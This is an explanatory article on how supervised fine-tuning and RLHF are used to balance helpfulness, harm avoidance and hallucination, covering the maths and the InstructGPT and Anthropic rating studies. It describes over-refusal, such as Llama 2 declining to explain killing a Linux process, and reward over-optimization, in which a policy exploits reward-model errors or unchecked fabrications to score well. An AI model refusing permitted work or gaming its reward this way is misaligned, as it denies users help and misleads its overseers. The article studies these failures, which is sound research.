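# Supervised Fine-Tuning and RLHF as Safety Tools: Balancing Helpfulness, Harm and Hallucination

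## The training pipeline and the outcomes it has to balance

A large language model is a neural network that is first trained, in a phase called pretraining, to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to be an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions, turns down some requests and admits when it has no answer. Two methods have been central to this second phase since 2022. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to reproduce example answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model. The reward model is a separate model trained on people's comparisons between answers.

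Developers use the same two methods for safety. The examples and comparisons that make a model useful are also meant to keep it from helping with crimes and from making up facts. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", but it is hard to get all of this from one model at once.

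### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To generate an answer, the computer samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability π(y | x) for every whole answer y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and training changes it.

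Pretraining does not make the policy answer questions. After "What is the capital of Peru?", a likely continuation is "What is the capital of Chile?", because the web contains many lists of quiz questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise contrasts a base model, which continues with similar text, with a tuned model, which answers directly.

Pretrained models also tend to generate false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model fitted well to error-free text will still generate errors. These errors involve facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their simplified setting, the share of questions about such facts that a pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once,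 for example, the model would be expected to give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. Later training has to reduce this existing tendency, and may add to it.

SFT comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. The loss, the number that training drives down, is the negative log-likelihood of the example answer:

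loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens yₜ of the answer. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.8, the loss drops to about 0.55. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data, but Lambert notes that in fine-tuning developers commonly leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model is trained to write answers and not users' questions.

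SFT shows the model only good answers, which limits what it can teach. Suppose an example gives someone's birth year as 1931. The loss falls as the probability of "1931" rises, whether that probability came from "1932" or from a nonsense word. It also falls whether or not the model could have learned the year beforehand. If it couldn't have, the example in effect trains the model to produce a plausible year.

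### Learning from comparisons

The next step also uses bad answers. The three-stage recipe of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). People find it hard to score an answer consistently out of ten, but much easier to say which of two answers is better. So raters compare answers, and the reward model learns scores that account for their choices. For InstructGPT, each rater ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

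To get from pairs to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, says that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training should make the raters' actual choices as probable as it can, and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

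loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.3 and another 1.3. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. With the gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case.

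The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A reward of 5 means only that an answer ranks above lower-scoring answers to the same prompt, not that it is good. An answer such as "I don't know" will therefore score well only if raters preferred it to confident alternatives in enough comparisons.

In the Anthropic study *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the predicted percentages by plotting how often their reward models picked the answer that raters had preferred against the size of the score gap. Reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone followed the logistic curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. This check covers the ordinary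 range of scores. They also found that the reward became unreliable as training pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

### Reinforcement learning on a leash

In the third stage the policy writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Developers do not maximize the score alone. They subtract a cost for moving away from the SFT model:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

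KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the SFT model rarely produces. The constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised.

For example, an answer with reward 2 that the policy writes as often as the SFT model did has no penalty, so it scores 2. An answer with reward 3 that has become eight times as likely has a penalty of β times log 8, or 2.08β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.21 and the second answer scores 2.79, well above the first. At β = 0.6 the penalty is 1.25 and the second answer scores 1.75, below the first. A high β therefore keeps the policy close to the SFT model with little gain in reward, while a low β lets it follow the reward model with little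 restraint.

The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers and can be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. With enough training, the policy will find and exploit those mistakes. This leads to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token to limit this problem. However, the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so a change that makes answers more truthful is penalized as much as an equally large change that makes them more flattering.

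The usual algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy answers a batch of prompts, and each answer's score is its reward minus the penalty. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer scored above the estimate and less likely if it scored below. It also removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a small fraction, often 20%, in a single round of updates. The policy then writes a new batch of answers.

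Reinforcement learning is the first stage in which the model learns from its own mistakes. The policy produces confident fabrications and needless refusals that no human author would have included in the fine-tuning examples, and low scores from the reward model make them rarer. But the reward model can penalize only the kinds of mistake that raters noticed. If raters overlook a false date because the paragraph around it reads well, the reward model learns to score such paragraphs highly, and the policy learns to write them.

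Many later experiments change the recipe in one of two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It keeps the pairwise loss above but replaces the score r(y) with β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is the starting model, so each comparison directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. This works because the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β), which can be solved for the reward. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO much easier to implement and tune than RLHF, and a standard choice for open-weight models. In its basic form, though, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and gets no scores for the new answers that the policy would write as it changes.

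The other change replaces human feedback with feedback from a model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better. This saves human labour but makes the outcome depend on the principles, as the same survey notes. The approach is in current use. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses its constitution directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Recent recipes also add rounds of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as a test suite for code, replaces the reward model.

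### Helping and refusing

Ouyang and colleagues adopted a definition of the target that much of the field still uses. A model should be helpful, meaning it helps users solve their task; honest, meaning it doesn't fabricate information or mislead them; and harmless, meaning it causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. To measure these qualities, researchers have to turn them into outcomes they can count. The simplest scheme for helpfulness and harm sorts outcomes by the kind of request and what the model does.

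| | Model complies | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable request | Help, of whatever quality | Over-refusal |
| Harmful request | Harmful compliance | Correct refusal |

Harmful compliance is help that a safety policy forbids. Over-refusal is declining a request that is in fact acceptable.

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" scores perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests. Its failures are all on acceptable requests, in the top row, which such a test leaves out. A model that complies with everything fails only on harmful requests, so a test of ordinary requests would not expose it. Bai and colleagues described a milder and more realistic version of the first failure, in which too much attention to avoiding harm leads to "safe" responses that do not address what the person needs. A claim that some training recipe made a model safer therefore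 needs both the rate of harmful compliance among harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal among acceptable ones.

The share of requests that are harmful also affects what proportion of refusals are mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a model refuses all 100 and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. About two-thirds of its refusals (198 of 298) are then mistakes, even though its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests would both look excellent.

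Some requests don't fit clearly into one row of the table. A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how to open a pin-tumbler lock without its key. Its row depends on the policy applied, and policies differ. Bai and colleagues deliberately wrote no detailed definition of "helpful" and "harmful" and let their crowdworkers interpret the terms, so their results concern harm as those workers judged it. Some answers don't fit clearly into one column either, since a model can explain in general terms how locks work and leave out the technique. Two studies can therefore put the same answer in different cells, and when they do, their percentages are not comparable.

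### Right, wrong or no answer

When a factual question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain by responding "I don't know" instead of guessing. Abstention can sound like a safety refusal, but it happens because the model lacks a reliable answer, not because the answer might be misused.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the three outcomes for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row adds an imaginary model that always answers "I don't know".

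| | Correct | Wrong (hallucination) | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A hypothetical model that only ever outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is as useless as a model that refuses every request. Kalai and colleagues had to account for this case in their proof, because such a model makes no errors and so no one can prove that every language model does.

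The two real models show the opposite danger. o4-mini is two percentage points higher on accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, but gives nearly three times as many false answers. Accuracy awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L / (1 + L). A model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if L = 1, and more than 75% likely if L = 3.

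Subtracting one point for each wrong answer in the table gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4, o4-mini −51 and the imaginary model 0, so the useless model comes first. This comparison is partly unfair to the real models, which were not told about the penalty before they answered. But a penalty for errors can correct the incentive to guess without measuring how useful a model is, so one still has to look at how many questions it got right.

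Researchers calculate the "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of false answers by different totals. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, false answers make up 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it attempted and 33% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For o4-mini, the figures are 75%, 76% and 99%. Training a model to abstain more will nearly always lower the first figure, but it lowers the second only if the model was more likely to be wrong on the questions it now skips than on those it still answers.

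### With a source text and without one

All of this concerns recall, where the model has no document to consult. In tasks that supply one, such as summarizing a letter or answering questions about a contract, hallucination means departing from the text. Ouyang and colleagues call these tasks closed-domain and count any information in the output that is not in the input as hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied context or instructions. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or reality. Their example of the intrinsic kind is a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The word has one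 D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

Either kind of error can occur without the other. If a summary of a hospital letter adds the patient's correct age, which the letter doesn't mention, the summary is true but unfaithful. An accurate summary of a false news story is faithful but repeats a falsehood. The two errors also need different supervision. A rater can catch an unfaithful summary by reading the source beside it, but catching a false birthday requires looking it up, which a rater in a hurry may not do. This gives good reason to expect human comparisons to work better against unfaithfulness than against factual errors, so results on summaries should not be assumed to hold for recall.

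### The cost to other abilities

Training for any of these outcomes can also unintentionally damage other abilities, such as translation or reading comprehension, a side effect called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers might not adopt a safety method that makes their model perform worse. To limit this damage, they mixed some pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, and found that this worked better than raising the KL penalty.

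The alignment tax depends on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues ran the same kind of training on models of very different sizes and tested them on standard language tasks. The small models performed much worse after training. Those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) performed better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about equally well when it did. The researchers warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

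## Theory: what happens when several goals share one reward

Reinforcement learning gives the policy a single number for each answer. When that number combines helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy, the developer has to decide how much gain in one makes up for a loss in another. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has an exact formula, so the consequences of each choice can be worked out in some detail.

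### The policy that training aims for

Take one prompt x. The objective is

Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where both sums run over all possible answers y, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. Now define a distribution π* by

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

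objective = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. The formula is best known from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which took it from earlier work. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) credits it to Korbak and colleagues (2022). Computing Z(x) exactly would require scoring every possible answer, so PPO only approaches π* by trial and error.

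The formula is easier to read as the odds of one answer against another:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Each extra β of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20. Training therefore reweights what the starting model already does. If the starting model writes an excellent answer once in a million tries, that answer needs a lead of about 1.4 at β = 0.1 to become as likely as one the model writes nearly always. Such a lead is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. This is one reason SFT matters so much, since it determines which answers reinforcement learning has to work with.

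### A sum, a constraint and a product

Suppose someone asks how to open a pin-tumbler lock without its key. The policy can give the full technique, explain in general terms how such locks work and suggest a locksmith, or refuse. The table lists an invented helpfulness score h and safety score s for each answer, both from 0 to 1, and shows four ways to combine them.

| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
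|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness h | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Safety s | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sum with 0.9 weight on safety | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Sum with 0.9 weight on helpfulness | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Product h · s | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

The weighted sum is highest for the partial answer when the safety weight is between about 0.27 and 0.83, for the refusal above that range, and for the full answer below it. The range is wide for this prompt, but the same weight has to be used for every prompt, and the range will be different for a question about medicines or malware.

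Instead of choosing a fixed weight, the developer can set a minimum d for average s and maximise average h subject to that constraint. The usual method gives the policy the reward h + λ(s − d), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises λ while average safety is below d and lowers it, though never below zero, while average safety is above d. The policy still learns from a weighted sum, with λ/(1 + λ) of the weight on safety, but training adjusts that weight. In the lock example, any λ between 0.375 and 5 favours the partial answer. Safe RLHF uses a constraint of this kind.

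However, the minimum applies only to average safety. If d = 0.8 and we ignore the KL penalty, a policy that always gives the partial answer has a safety of 0.9, which is above the minimum. Giving the full technique one time in eight would lower average safety to 0.8 and raise average helpfulness from 0.60 to about 0.64. This still satisfies the constraint, but a burglar who asks repeatedly will soon get the technique. Preventing this requires a minimum for each answer, which is harder to train for.

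Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a high reward only to answers that do reasonably well on both. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the use of this product in training OpenAI's GPT-5. The product can also select compromises that no weighted sum would. If the best partial answer scored only 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, either the full answer or the refusal would beat it under any choice of weights, but its product of 0.225 would still be the highest of the three.

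However, the product makes sense only for scores with a meaningful zero, such as grades against a written policy. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no meaningful zero, because only the differences between them matter. Adding 10 to the three helpfulness scores here would leave those differences unchanged but change the products to 1.09, 9.54 and 10.1, and the refusal would rank first.

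The trained policy's behavior depends on the starting model and β as well as on the ranking. Suppose the starting model gives the full answer 70% of the time, the partial answer 10% and the refusal 20%. With the product reward and β = 0.1, the formula for π* multiplies these probabilities by e^0.9, e^5.4 and e^1.0, giving 1.72, 22.14 and 0.54. Dividing by their total, 24.41, gives about 7%, 91% and 2%. With the same reward and β = 0.5, the full answer would remain the most likely, at 61%.

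The equal-weight sum also ranks the partial answer first, but at β = 0.1 it raises that answer only to 54%, with the full answer at 31%. Using h + s instead of the average of h and s doubles every gap between rewards, and the partial answer then reaches 92%. The 54% figure therefore doesn't show that products train better than sums. Multiplying all rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it, so a fair experiment has to tune β separately for each reward.

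Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores works less well for a plainly harmful request with no safe partial answer. If full compliance scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, the products are 0 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, this difference raises the odds of refusing by a factor of only 2.7, so a model that started at 70% compliance and 20% refusal would still comply more often than not. If the refusal instead explains itself and offers a useful alternative, and raters give it 0.5 for helpfulness, the odds rise by a factor of 148. Yuan and colleagues count such help towards the helpfulness score.

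### When the reward model is wrong

So far the scores have been correct. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and the exponential in π* magnifies them. Suppose the starting model occasionally, one time in a thousand, gives the full lock technique in the style of a museum catalogue, and the reward model is taken in and scores its safety at 0.9 instead of 0.1. The answer now has a product of 0.81, the highest of all. (Its probability comes out of the full answer's 70%.)

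| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "museum" answers | 0.1% | 12% | 69% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Average true score | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Loosening the penalty keeps raising the score, but true quality rises at first and then falls. This is over-optimization, and here a single mistake about a very rare answer is enough to cause it.

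Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against the small models and watched the gold score. They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score followed

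best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that they fitted for each setup. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about seven times for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test: Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

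Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimize more. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, which was the most awkward finding for standard practice. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

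They also considered why the curve turns down. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising with the score, but more slowly. If quality and noise had equal variance, for example, half of each gain in score would be a gain in true quality. This kind of noise can't explain the fall, which they attributed mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

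This work left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified model in which answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is smaller than the logarithmic term, quadrupling K doubles the possible gain. Once K exceeds that term, more optimization cannot help without more data, and adding data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

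Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, and this curve explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from the starting model instead of training a policy, so they tested something close to the formula for π* rather than PPO. The theorem explains why gains stop but not why they reverse, because the ideal reward model in the proof never makes the policy worse.

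Dropping the reward model does not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also describes DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall. Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" with learned rewards. That seems right about the risk, but the measurements also show that better reward models and more data can delay it considerably.

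All of these studies use a gold model, which judges consistently, so they leave out a second source of over-optimization, in which human raters prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation. It matters most for factual errors, which raters can easily miss.

### When a guess pays

Suppose the partial answer to the lock question includes an invented burglary statistic, and raters who don't check it raise the answer's helpfulness score from 0.6 to 0.7. The product rises from 0.54 to 0.63, and at β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of this version over the honest one by 2.5, even though no part of the reward was meant to encourage fabrication.

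The same thing happens with plain factual questions. When a correct answer earns 1, abstention 0 and an error −c, the rule for benchmark penalties carries over to training: a guess pays only if the model's confidence exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 0, every guess pays. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

During training, c determines how strongly the policy moves towards guessing. For a group of questions that the model would get right 30% of the time and cannot tell apart, at β = 0.1, setting c = 0 multiplies the odds of guessing over abstaining by 20, while c = 1 divides them by 55. This reasoning applies to new questions. On the training questions, the policy may simply memorize the correct answers, because the reward also reveals them.

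The rule assumes that raters catch every error. If they catch only a share q of errors and reward the rest as correct, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/(q(1 + c)). With c = 3, the threshold is 75% if raters catch every error and 50% if they catch half. If they catch only a quarter, every guess is worthwhile despite the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because developers choose models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks set c to zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Guessing is provably the best way to score on such tests. But no theorem can establish that developers' pursuit of those scores is the main cause of hallucination in their models, because that is a claim about the industry.

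### What the hallucination theorems prove

A separate line of theory concerns why models make so many false guesses. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can infer from other facts. Their argument has three steps.

1. Some true facts never appear in the training data. The share of such facts in new text is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.
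2. A well-fitted model gives unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text. It has learned that people write about lunches it has never read about.
3. Nearly all unseen statements of this kind are false, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones. So nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

The result is that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections. A model is calibrated when the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. If 20% of facts appear once, a miscalibration of 15% lowers the minimum hallucination rate from about 20% to about 5%.

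The proof assumes a static world, a model that writes without a prompt, and independent training documents that contain no errors and at most one such fact each. It also assumes that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, though a weaker version of the theorem relaxes this last assumption. Several of these assumptions favor the model. For example, errors in the training data would normally increase hallucination. The limit also has little bearing on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or on arithmetic, where rules determine the answer.

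The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues added prompts and abstention, and it covered other kinds of error by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the language model as the judge by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

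where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, and δ measures miscalibration at that one probability threshold. A model that misjudges 10% of the test must generate errors about 20% of the time, if the other terms are small. They should be small for birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

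They also derive a minimum error rate for a calibrated model on facts that appear once. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them birthdays seen once, the minimum is about 18%. With one million examples, the correction terms are much larger and the minimum is under 8%.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in an assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. The theorem does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Losing calibration as a model of text is not a defect in an assistant, because an assistant should not reproduce the text of the web, including its falsehoods, and it can still say accurately how sure it is.

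*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that hallucination is built into the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. It argues that better incentives change only surface behavior and that a cure needs an added component that checks claims. The database example shows that a language system need not hallucinate, but a database is not a trained transformer, so the example doesn't show that better rewards would stop a transformer from hallucinating. The success of an added checker doesn't show that nothing else could work, either. The objection is right that abstention requires a model to detect when it lacks the information to answer, and changing c does not guarantee that it can.

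A different worry is how Kalai and Vempala define a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework counts something as a fact only if the source of the training text could contain it. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. This would be a serious flaw in a theory of scientific discovery, but it matters much less for details like what someone had for lunch or when they were born, where a new statement is nearly always false. Kalai and Vempala also note that their result still holds if truth depends on the world instead of the training source.

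### Conflicts in the goals and conflicts in the training

Some of the conflict in the lock example is inherent. A locked-out tenant and a burglar need the same instructions, so if the model cannot tell who is asking, it must either refuse the tenant or help the burglar, even if it was trained with a perfect reward. Likewise, no training can make a model give a definite and reliable answer about an unrecorded birthday. More information would ease either conflict, but a better reward formula would not.

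Other conflicts come from how people set up the training. Lambert recalls that Llama 2's chat models, released by Meta in 2023, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means closing a program. A full answer would have been both helpful and safe, so the two goals didn't conflict. He attributes such refusals to both the guidelines for the training data and the training methods. Similarly, setting c to zero makes scoring well conflict with being honest, even though the goals themselves don't conflict.

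Limited ability can also look like a conflict between goals. Suppose the starting model wrote the partial lock answer only once in 10,000 attempts, gave the full answer 75% of the time and otherwise refused. With the product reward and β = 0.1, even the ideal policy would give the partial answer less than 1% of the time and the full answer 72% of the time. The results would look like a conflict between compliance and refusal, but the cause would be that the starting model could rarely produce the partial answer.

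Experiments can help tell these cases apart. If a new recipe reduces both harmful compliance and over-refusal, on the same requests and with the same policy, then at least part of the earlier trade-off was not inherent. Failure to improve both doesn't prove that the trade-off is inherent, since the recipe may just be poor.

Theory cannot determine the weights, the minimum level of safety or the penalty c, because these express how bad one mistake is compared with another. Inventing a weight limit for a lift, for example, is worse than inventing a meaning for an acronym, because it could kill someone. Theory also explains little about how training on one prompt affects others. The formula for π* treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. A model that learns to refuse the lock question may start refusing questions about door hinges as well, and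 we can't predict from the formula whether it will.

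## Human ratings of the first tuned assistants

Two studies from 2022 used human ratings to test how well models met these goals. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tuned GPT-3, its pretrained model from 2020, mainly to be helpful. Anthropic trained its models both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and some became too cautious to be of much use. Both companies' models were far weaker than today's, but most later training recipes build on their methods.

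### The raters and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings.

The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the models. Nearly half asked for open-ended writing, such as a short story.

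Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They explain that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. They had put helpfulness first in training to avoid some difficult design decisions about refusals. InstructGPT's results on harm and hallucination therefore come from RLHF with a reward that favoured helpfulness, and a different reward might have given different results.

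Anthropic used looser instructions and screened workers less. Bai and colleagues recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later on Upwork. They took the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged them by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. They did not filter workers by whether their choices agreed with the researchers' own.

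### A strong preference for the tuned models

In 85 ± 3% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3. Both models had 175 billion parameters. When GPT-3's prompt began with examples of instructions being followed, contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

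The small model could win without knowing more than GPT-3. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The training used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. This fits the theory that RLHF mostly reweights answers the starting model could already produce. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests, so a much smaller model could do better just by giving an explanation.

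SFT accounts for part of the gain, so a fairer test of RLHF compares InstructGPT with a model tuned only with SFT. At full size, raters preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of those comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues checked two obvious ways the test might have favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written the test prompts for instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3. They also hired new contractors, who had produced none of the training data, to rate the outputs. The results barely changed in either case.

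### Did RLHF reduce hallucination?

People cite InstructGPT both as proof that RLHF reduces hallucination and as proof that it makes hallucination worse. The two claims use different baselines.

Contractors marked whether each answer to a closed-domain task, such as a summary, contained information that was missing from the source. Ouyang and colleagues report that 41% of GPT-3's answers did, against 21% of InstructGPT's. Their paper also has a chart of the results by training stage, and OpenAI published figures for the same comparison, combining models of different sizes:

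| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information (closed-domain tasks) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
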